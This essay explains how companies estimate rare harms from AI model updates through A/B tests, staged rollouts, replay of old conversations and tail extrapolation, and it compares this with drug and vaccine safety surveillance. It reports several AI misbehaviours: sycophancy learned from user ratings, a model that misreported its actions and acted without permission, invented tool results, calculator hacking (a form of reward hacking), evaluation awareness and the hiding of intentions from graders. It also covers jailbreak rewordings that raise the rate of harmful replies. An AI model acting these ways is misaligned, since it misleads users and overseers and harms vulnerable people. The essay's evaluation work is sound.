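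OpenAI blamed the combination of changes in the update, one of which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI then used the same kind of ratings to judge the updated model in the A/B test, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well whether or not its answers were good for users.

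OpenAI rolled back to the version from late March, GG, which was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. A comparison of HH with GG would not have revealed that GG was too sycophantic.

OpenAI promised to block launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or testers' judgment. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In some cases it would first offer an update to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. Because volunteers are not a random sample of users, this phase cannot measure how common a problem is, though volunteers may describe problems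 well. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

OpenAI seems to have kept its promise about blocking launches. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the company canceled the model's planned October 2026 release because it had become worse in two respects: it did not always tell users honestly what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

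### A missing measure and a small sample

The GPT-4o release failed mainly because OpenAI did not measure the right outcome. The sycophancy was common enough for users to notice right away. OpenAI has not published a rate, but suppose the update doubled the share of sycophantic conversations from 2% to 4%. A test could have detected that with fewer than 1,200 conversations per model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a test on 0.1% of them would have included 500,000 people. A larger test would only have measured users' preference for HH more precisely and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

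The faults that Anthropic investigated in August and September 2025 were also not rare, since one of them affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from the start. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the final scores hardly changed.

An experiment can also fail because of low power, when a company measures the right outcome but sees too few cases to detect a change. This may have happened with GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. OpenAI reported in the model's system card (its published safety report) that the candidate did worse than its predecessor on offline self-harm tests. The company then checked conversations from its online experiment and found no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. It promised to investigate the discrepancy and keep monitoring after launch.

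Both results could be correct, because offline prompts are harder than most real conversations. But the live result is reassuring only if the experiment included enough conversations about self-harm. If the old model gives an undesirable reply in 1 in 1,000 such conversations and the candidate does so twice as often, 2,350 conversations per model would produce an average of 2.35 undesirable replies from the old model and 4.7 from the candidate, a difference that chance could easily hide.

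### Why small tests exaggerate what they find

When an underpowered test detects a real increase in harm, it usually overstates the increase. In the running example, a trial of 2 million user-weeks produces an average of two harms at the old rate and four at the doubled rate, and the alarm goes off at six. Six is three times the old average, so the trial can detect the doubling only when chance makes it look like at least a tripling. Trials that set off the alarm record 6.9 harms on average, about 3.5 times the old average, so they overstate the increase by a factor of about two and a half.

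When an experiment has low power, a statistically significant result tends to exaggerate the effect, which Kohavi and colleagues call the *winner's curse*. They cite neuroscience studies with power of roughly 8% to 31%, whose initial findings exaggerated effects by an estimated 25% to 50%. When power falls below 10%, the chance that a statistically significant result points in the wrong direction approaches 50%, so a company might conclude that a slightly worse model is safer than the old one.

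A significant result can also be a false alarm. Kohavi and colleagues calculate the *false positive risk*, the chance that there is no real effect behind a significant result:

risk = απ / (απ + power × (1 − π))

Here α is the false-alarm rate in the direction of interest, and π is the chance, judged before the test, that the change has no effect. In the running example, the candidate had a 90% chance of leaving the harm rate unchanged and a 10% chance of doubling it. Raising the alarm at six harms gives a false-alarm rate of 1.7% and a power of 21%, so about 41% of alarms would be false.

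Their main example is a website test in which 12 of 75 visitors responded to a new page, compared with 3 of 82 for the old one, which the website reported as a 337% improvement. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that detecting a more realistic 10% improvement would have taken 41,642 visitors per page, and they put the false positive risk at 63% or more. A commenter on the paper objected that if the true improvement was 337%, about 80 visitors per page would be plenty. They disagree about which effects are plausible, and Kohavi answered that improvements of more than 5% are rare. The three researchers have worked on tens of thousands of A/B tests, but nobody has a comparable record for rare harms caused by model updates. A tenfold increase in a harm is not absurd, so a company should take a large measured increase more seriously than a web team should take a 337% rise in sales.

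An alarm is a good reason to pause a release, but the harm count that triggered it is a poor estimate of how harmful the candidate model is. If the company adjusts the model and repeats the trial, it will probably count fewer harms even if the adjustment did nothing, because the first count was unusually high. The company may then credit the adjustment for a drop that was due to chance.

Unequal group sizes can also distort results. Kohavi and colleagues simulated trials with a million users, an event that happened to 1 in 10,000 of them, and no real difference between the versions. With 10% of users in each group, a standard t-test gave false alarms at about the intended rate of 2.5% in each direction. When the comparison group grew to 90% of users, the test found the event significantly rarer in the small group 5.75% of the time and significantly more common only 0.96% of the time. If the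 event is a harm, the test will show too many false improvements in the small group and be slow to detect real increases. Methods designed for small counts, such as the Poisson calculation in the running example, avoid this problem.

### Choosing rollout percentages under a risk budget

A company that raises the candidate's share in stages has to decide how many users to add each time. Li and colleagues developed an algorithm for this decision. The company first sets a budget, the total damage it will accept during the rollout, and a tolerance, the acceptable chance of exceeding that budget. The damage from a stage is the difference between how users fared on the new version and how they would have fared on the old one, added up over everyone who got the new version. Nobody can observe how those users would have fared on the old version, so the algorithm estimates it from the control group.

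The company divides its tolerance for exceeding the budget among the stages. With ten stages and a 5% tolerance, each stage can have about a 0.5% chance of exceeding it. Before each stage, the algorithm updates its estimates of the average outcome under both versions and predicts the range of total costs for different group sizes. It then chooses the largest group that keeps the risk within that stage's share, up to half of all users. The group can grow faster after good results and shrinks after bad ones, to zero if the budget has run out.

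In most of Li and colleagues' simulations, the rollout exceeded its budget about 1.2% of the time, well within the 5% tolerance. The method failed when the new version became more harmful with each stage, because the algorithm set each group's size based on earlier, milder results. The method requires effects that stay roughly constant or improve, and users whose outcomes do not influence one another.

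For harms that nobody has yet seen, the size of the first stage depends on the rate of extra harm the company assumes. Suppose the company in the running example, with 100 million weekly users, accepts ten extra harms. If it assumes that the candidate adds one harm per million user-weeks, it can start with 10% of its users for a week. If the candidate might add 100 per million, it can start with only 0.1%.

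If nobody in either group suffers the harm during the first stage, the standard version of the method estimates both the average harm and its variation as zero, and so allows the candidate to go to half of all users. But by the rule of three, zero harms in 100,000 user-weeks rules out only rates above about 30 per million user-weeks. At that rate, 50 million users would suffer about 1,500 harms in a week. A company can avoid this error by setting a pessimistic variance itself or by using a statistical model suited to rare counts.

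The budget also limits what a company can learn from the rollout. Reliably detecting a doubling takes at least 10 to 13 extra harms, so a company that accepts only five must stop before it can expect to detect the doubling. A harm that is missing from the outcome measure doesn't count against the budget at all. If OpenAI had used this method with user satisfaction as the outcome, HH would have looked like an improvement, and the algorithm would have sped up its release.

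### Limits that more users do not remove

A one-week experiment can't show what happens in a user's sixth week with the candidate, even if it includes 100 million people. Some of the people in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation were caught up in delusional conversations for weeks or months. A holdback group, which stays on the old model, can extend the comparison, but only after promotion. Companies can also simulate long conversations, though these tests don't cover months of use. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user keeps responding to the model, because some problems appear only in long exchanges.

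OpenAI had already studied effects that take longer to appear with researchers at MIT, who followed 981 people asked to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who are struggling may also talk to a chatbot more, so this does not prove that heavy use harmed them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the study led the safety researchers to suggest encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break, but some employees thought it was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI acted on the suggestion only months later, after reports of severe effects on users.

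The worst harms may happen outside the chat. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. In a company's usage data, someone who dies or enters a hospital may look the same as someone who lost interest. The conversations may contain signs of self-harm or distress, but OpenAI was not yet searching for them.

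Users may also like what harms them. In August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. It was less validating, and experts considered it safer, but some users found it cold. That October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company that judges models by how often people return could reject the safer one.

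Averages can hide harm to a small number of vulnerable people. If a candidate makes 99% of users better off by one point on some scale and 1% worse off by 20 points, the average still rises by 0.79 points, and a larger experiment will only measure that rise more precisely. Mental-health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking might make up 5% to 15% of the population. Randomization puts similar shares of these people in both groups, so analysts could compare their outcomes separately if they knew which users they were. But testing many subgroups until one shows a difference produces false findings. Kohavi and colleagues recommend choosing the subgroup in advance and running a new experiment to check the result.

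Companies cannot set a guardrail for a harm nobody has thought of. In August 2025, a server error occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and Anthropic added a test for this only afterwards. Randomized experiments have an advantage here, because a company that keeps the conversations from both groups can define a new harm later and count it in each. For example, when its testers first objected to HH, OpenAI could have scored saved replies from both versions for sycophancy before the launch. But someone has to suspect a problem first, and privacy rules have to let the company keep and examine the conversations. Anthropic's rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those users have not reported, which slowed its investigation.

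## Estimating rare behavior before release by replay and extrapolation

A company can test a candidate model without exposing users to it by having the model answer old conversations and sending its replies to a grader. The size of the test then depends on computing power. OpenAI described its version of this method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026.

### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to forecast how often a candidate model will misbehave after release. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message as a *prefix*, and the candidate writes the next reply in a setup as close as possible to the live product. An automated audit then searches these replies for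 new kinds of misbehavior, which the researchers add to a fixed list. For each behavior on the list, a grader model identifies the replies that show it, and their share of all replies is the forecast for the released model. After release, the researchers check the forecast by running the same graders on live traffic.

The candidate writes only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. Still, using the old model's earlier replies makes it harder to detect harms that build up slowly. A candidate that flatters people slightly more in every reply could, over weeks, lead them into conversations that the old model's traffic doesn't contain.

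Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases of reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were disallowed content, such as unsafe replies about self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which a person in a crisis might well choose.

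The main test was on GPT-5.4. The team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, so the new forecasts came too late to inform the release decision, but the team did not look at the outcomes until the next day.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment Simulation did best at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next, and the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, was right in 7 of the 13. Across all tracked behaviors, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes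 this large.

The result comes from only thirteen cases and is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 64%. A company also doesn't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. With the small changes included, Deployment Simulation's predictions were right in 20 of 27 cases, and predictions from the difficult prompts were right in 16.

The forecasts missed the actual rates by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000, and half of the forecasts were further off. OpenAI puts the worst errors at roughly ten times the median.

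For GPT-5.4, however, reusing the rates from GPT-5.2 would have worked about as well. Deployment Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 more stable ones. It narrowly beat the difficult prompts on average, but that result includes corrections for errors the team found after the outcomes were known, so Williams and colleagues do not count it as confirmation. The original forecasts from March, the only ones that a release decision could have used, did not clearly beat either alternative.

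Reusing the old rate as the forecast will always look accurate when the rate changes little, but it can never predict a change. The individual forecasts show what Deployment Simulation adds and where it fails.

| Behavior (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
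| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was very accurate, and OpenAI could have used it to anticipate a tripling. The forecast for emotional reliance missed a 2.5-fold rise. The rise in reinforced delusions is harder to interpret because GPT-5.2's rate is probably based on only about seven flagged replies.

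### Calculator hacking

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its trainers wanted. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 release and concluded that the audit would have revealed the behavior before release. This is good evidence that old conversations can bring out a new behavior, but calculator hacking was the only new form of misalignment the team knew of in that traffic, and it was fairly common.

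Calculator hacking also had the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. Its rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but the forecast was 21 times too low and implied that the behavior would almost disappear.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own live traffic. Because the conversations were the same, any remaining difference from its live replies had to come from the simulation. Simulation error explained most of the largest misses, including the one for calculator hacking. The team suspects that the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product, a difference it has since corrected. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, but the corrected simulation still needs to be tested on another release.

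### How rare a behavior replay can measure

OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. An entirely new behavior must be more common than that to be noticed. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 live conversations with GPT-5.4 and assumed that they would notice any new behavior that occurred at least ten times, which let them rule out only new behaviors more common than about 1 in 35,000.

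The harm in the running example affects one user-week in a million. If each user sends 21 messages a week, that is one message in 21 million, about a hundred times too rare for this method. Under the same assumption, a harm at OpenAI's limit would occur about 126,000 times a week among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users.

OpenAI could replay more conversations. Detecting a doubling of the harm in the running example would take about 490 million replies per model, which is 2% of a week's messages at that scale. But a larger replay reduces only the error due to chance. If the simulation is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and sometimes by a factor of 20, that error alone could look like a doubling.

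Replaying old conversations with both models helps because errors that affect them equally cancel out in the comparison. Williams and colleagues used simulated rates for both models to predict the direction of a change. But the errors may not be equal. A candidate that relies more on tools will be affected more when those tools are simulated poorly.

### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users, a problem called *evaluation awareness*. Replay should reduce it, since the prompts come from real people. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior as tests or real use. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 99–100% of records from traditional evaluations. It seemed to recognize the traditional evaluations by exam-style questions and similar features of their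 format.

The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about oversight, such as what a grader might want to see. They found such thoughts in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, compared with 62–76% in two groups of alignment tests. These results remove much of the doubt about whether the model is only pretending to behave well in replays. But they rely on written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

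### Tools and public conversations

Replay is harder when a model can act. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and the original files may since have been changed or deleted. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. The simulator could see the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to network services. A third model, acting as judge, then tried to pick the real session from a pair. When the simulator had none of these resources, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the judge did so 49.5% of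 the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Nubank, a bank, also uses made-up tool responses to screen its customer-service agents. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the bank can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and has caught failed tool calls this way. A batch of that size finds common faults, and Nubank still relies on live evaluation to decide what to deploy.

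Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts for recent OpenAI models based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times larger for the behaviors most closely tied to agents, as expected from a collection of mostly short chats.

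### Forecasting the worst query

Replay usually draws one reply per prefix, which either shows the harm or doesn't. Drawing many replies to the same query gives more information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a single reply to it shows a given behavior. A query that doesn't produce the behavior in a thousand replies may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and knowing that probability helps predict whether the behavior will appear when people send many more queries.

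The highest elicitation probabilities matter most, because a few dangerous queries can account for most of the harm. They are also the ones that a small test is likely to miss. Jones and colleagues estimate them with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

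ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest elicitation probability, which marks the top 1%, is 10⁻⁶, and the highest, which marks the top 0.1%, is 10⁻⁴. For simplicity, this example fits the line to these two points alone. When the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, the exponent will be 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 queries, a probability of about 0.2%, and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000, a probability of about 1.7%.

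If users ask each of those 100,000 queries once, the forecast implies roughly a 10% chance of at least one harmful reply, and the ten worst queries account for more than half of that risk. Asking each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have produced no harmful replies.

The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the highest probability in the test had been 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would be 18%, and if it had been 10⁻⁵, 0.03%.

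Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model generated up to 100,000 queries about each one, and they used small samples to forecast the worst query in larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

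Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from the model, but a harmful reply can be worded in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled repeated replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

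They also assumed that future queries would resemble the tested ones, and their largest samples were at most a thousand times the size of the tests. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten can help show whether a jailbreak is likely to appear at all, but it is far too coarse to show that a candidate has doubled the rate of an existing harm.

### Importance and stratified sampling

Measuring a small elicitation probability by brute force takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most predictable reply, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

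*Importance sampling* reduces the number of replies needed. The researchers make an altered copy of the model that does harm more often, draw replies from the copy, and correct for the alteration. Angell and colleagues make the copy by shifting the model's internal activations away from refusal. If p(x) is the original model's probability of writing reply x, q(x) is the copy's probability, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

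(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 times, and the altered copy does so once in five. Out of 500 replies from the copy, about 100 will be harmful. If the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each harmful reply, each counts as 1/2,000 of a case. The total is 0.05 cases in 500 replies, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's true rate. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million replies for the same precision.

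Actual savings are much smaller because the weights given to replies vary. A single harmful reply that the original model is half as likely to write as the copy counts as half a case and raises the estimate elevenfold. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. Their method needs access to the model's parameters, which a company has for its own candidate.

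They also showed that a single query can reveal little, because the probability of harm often changed by orders of magnitude when another model reworded the request without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability of harm rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings.

*Stratified sampling* applies a similar idea to the conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest using it to extend Deployment Simulation to rarer failures, by replaying more of the conversations where misbehavior is likely and then correcting for the oversampling.

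Suppose 1% of conversations are risky, and the candidate does harm in 1 in 10,000 of those and never in the others. Its overall rate is then one in a million, so a random sample of a million conversations would contain one case on average. If the company instead replays 500,000 risky conversations and 500,000 ordinary ones, it will find about 50 cases among the risky ones. Since risky conversations make up 1% of traffic, the company can estimate the overall rate at one in a million, with a margin of error of less than a third.

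Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the ordinary conversations. By the rule of three, observing no harmful behavior in 500,000 of them rules out only rates above 6 in a million, so they could still add several times as much harm as the risky ones. Stratified sampling gives a precise estimate for the kinds of conversation where people already expect trouble, but certifying the overall rate still takes millions of ordinary conversations.

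### Working toward the tail in stages

Two further methods approach the rare behavior in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, which needs only a model's answers. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% with the most extreme results. It then makes small changes to those prompts to produce new ones with results at least as extreme, keeps the top 10% again, and repeats this until enough prompts reach the target. Multiplying the shares from all the stages gives the estimated probability of the behavior.

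For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the target was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A tenth of the first prompts produced more than 878 tokens. A tenth of the next set exceeded 1,719, and a tenth of the set after that exceeded 8,118. About a third of the last set reached 20,000. The estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate used 3,700 prompts. Random sampling with the same number of prompts would have found about one such answer.

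Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for excessive length and endless repetition, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessive length only. These behaviors waste computing power, but they are very different from reinforcing a delusion. A mathematical procedure picked the strings of tokens used as prompts, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of a hundred. The researchers say their probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use, and they checked only the higher ones against direct sampling.

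Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used methods from statistical physics to estimate how often a tiny model trained on children's stories wrote text that was very hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story short, had the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favored harder text. They then combined samples drawn with different strengths of this preference and corrected for the resulting bias. With about 400 million tokens, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could reach with the same number.

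Both methods need to measure a behavior by degree, so that milder cases can help estimate how often more extreme ones occur. Answer length and reading difficulty can be measured this way, but many harms have no obvious scale. Dorman and colleagues suggest building a smoother substitute measure, perhaps from the reward models used in training, but the estimate then depends on how well the substitute tracks the real harm.

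### What stands in for the missing data

None of these studies measured a harm that occurs at a rate of one in millions in ordinary use. A company could in principle do so by combining their methods. In the running example, detecting a doubling takes about 490 million replies per model. If all the harm occurs in an identifiable 1% of conversations, replaying only those reduces the number to 4.9 million. If importance sampling then reduces it by another factor of 10 to 20, as it did for Angell and colleagues, 250,000 to 500,000 replies would be enough, which is fewer than Williams and colleagues analyzed.

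Each reduction relies on an assumption in place of data. The first assumption is that future conversations will resemble past ones, apart from the model's replies. This held fairly well across the GPT-5 releases, but Williams and colleagues caution that it may fail when a model gains a major new ability, because people will start making requests that don't appear in old conversations.

Extrapolation assumes a smooth tail, in which moderately dangerous queries show how dangerous the worst ones will be. It cannot predict a fault that a single odd input triggers, or a fault outside the model, like the server error that made Claude insert Thai characters into English answers.

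The grader may be the weakest point. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, every query appears to have an elicitation probability of at least about 1 in 10,000, and a line fitted to values below that reflects the grader's mistakes. Importance sampling makes this worse. In the example with 500 replies, each real harm counted as 1/2,000 of a case, but a harmless reply counts as about 1.25 cases on average. A single false flag would therefore make the estimated rate about 26 times too high unless people checked the flags.

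## How harms missed by drug and vaccine trials were found

Drug regulators also must decide from samples too small to reveal rare harms. They cannot replay last year's cases with a new drug, so they approve it based on clinical trials and keep looking for harms once people are using it.

### How many people take a medicine before approval

*Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) covers 200 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010, and counts how many people had taken each one before approval. The median was 1,708 people for a standard medicine and 438 for an orphan medicine, which treats a rare disease. Only 19 of the 200 medicines had been taken by more than 5,000 people. A similar count in Britain in the late 1980s had found a median of 1,480, so the median had grown little in two decades.

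These sizes roughly match what regulators ask for. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) is a guideline shared by Europe, the United States and Japan for drugs taken long-term for non-life-threatening conditions. It recommends about 1,500 people in total (Duijnhoven and colleagues give 1,000 to 1,500), with at least 300 taking the drug for six months and 100 for a year. According to the guideline, if none of those 100 has a serious reaction, it is reasonably certain that the true one-year rate is no higher than 3%. This limit follows from the rule of three, which can be used to calculate limits for the other groups in the same way.

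| People who took the medicine | Highest harm rate compatible with no cases (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 (ICH minimum for one year) | 1 in 33 |
| 300 (ICH minimum for six months) | 1 in 100 |
| 438 (median orphan medicine) | 1 in 146 |
| 1,500 (ICH total) | 1 in 500 |
| 1,708 (median standard medicine) | 1 in 569 |

If a medicine harms one user in 10,000, there is an 84% chance that nobody in a group of 1,708 users will suffer the harm. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterize harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

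A harm that also occurs without the medicine is harder to detect. In trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, about 36 in 10,000 patients in the comparison groups had heart attacks, and a 2007 analysis that pooled many trials estimated that the drug raised the odds by 43%. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated that a single trial would have needed about 30,000 patients in each group to detect such an increase. They wanted at least 1,000 people to take a medicine meant for long-term use for an extended period before approval, but they did not think patients and doctors would accept the delay from much larger trials.

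### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in young children. In the late 1990s it killed an estimated 600,000 of them a year worldwide, though only about 20 in the United States. On August 31, 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine for infants made by Wyeth.

In trials before the rotavirus vaccine was licensed, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants in the control groups developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The difference was not statistically significant, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention report *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. If the vaccine had no effect, chance alone would put at least five of the six cases in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time.

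Officials still took the five cases seriously. The package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines recommended watching for it. The FDA also required Wyeth to fund a follow-up study at Kaiser Permanente, a health-care organization in Northern California.

The first warning came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), to which doctors, manufacturers and families report suspected harms. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* describes ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield, received between December 1998 and early June 1999. In the previous eight years, VAERS had received four such reports for all other vaccines combined. By early July, the number of reports after RotaShield had risen to 15.

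CDC compared this number with what chance would produce. Before the vaccine, hospitals in New York had treated about 51 cases a year per 100,000 infants. Infants had received roughly 1.5 million doses of RotaShield, so the number of cases expected within a week of a dose was

1,500,000 × 7/365 × 51/100,000 ≈ 15

Only 12 of the 15 reported cases had begun within a week of vaccination, no more than chance would explain. But CDC knew that many cases go unreported, and it later estimated that VAERS had received reports of only about half. The timing was also suspicious, because 13 of the 15 infants had fallen ill after the first of their three doses.

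The New York rate was probably too high a benchmark for those 13 infants. It was an average over the first year of life, but infants usually got their first dose at about two months. *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2013) cites hospital data in which the rate rises from 12 per 100,000 at nine weeks of age to a peak of 62 per 100,000 at about six months.

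CDC then looked at early results from Kaiser and Minnesota. At Kaiser, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants of similar age, but there were so few cases that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota's rate for the same week was similar to Kaiser's. No single source was conclusive, but all three suggested a higher risk after vaccination. The next rotavirus season was also four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm. On July 16, 1999, ten and a half months after licensing, CDC recommended postponing further doses.

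Larger studies confirmed the link. Three to seven days after a first dose, infants were 37 times as likely as unvaccinated infants to develop intussusception. The vaccine caused an estimated one extra case per 5,000 to 11,000 infants, so only one or two extra cases would have been expected among the 10,054 infants vaccinated before licensing. By the time Wyeth withdrew RotaShield in October 1999, more than 500,000 infants had received it, according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013), so it had probably caused about 45 to 100 cases.

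### Two harms of COVID-19 vaccines

The Janssen COVID-19 vaccine, made by Johnson & Johnson, caused a much rarer harm. On April 13, 2021, *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) announced that the agencies were reviewing six US cases of blood clots after more than 6.8 million doses. The clots had formed in veins that drain the brain, in people who also had low levels of platelets. This combination is unusual because platelets help blood to clot.

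The United States paused use of Johnson & Johnson's Janssen vaccine and resumed it days later with a warning to health-care providers, according to NPR's *FDA limits Johnson & Johnson's COVID vaccine to some people* (2022). In December 2021, the CDC recommended the mRNA vaccines over Janssen's. By March 2022, the FDA had confirmed 60 cases of clotting with low platelets, or 3.23 per million doses, and nine of the cases were fatal. The FDA restricted the vaccine in 2022 to people who, for example, had limited access to mRNA vaccines or wanted Janssen's despite the risk.

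At 3.23 cases per million, a trial would have to vaccinate about 930,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Early reports can also understate a risk, whereas a small experiment that detects a harm tends to exaggerate it. The first six reports amounted to 0.9 cases per million doses, less than a third of the later figure, probably because some people had not yet fallen ill and some doctors had not yet connected the illness to the vaccine.

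VAERS also helped reveal that mRNA COVID-19 vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The finding led to a warning and to new dosing advice for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites this case as a lesson for AI developers.

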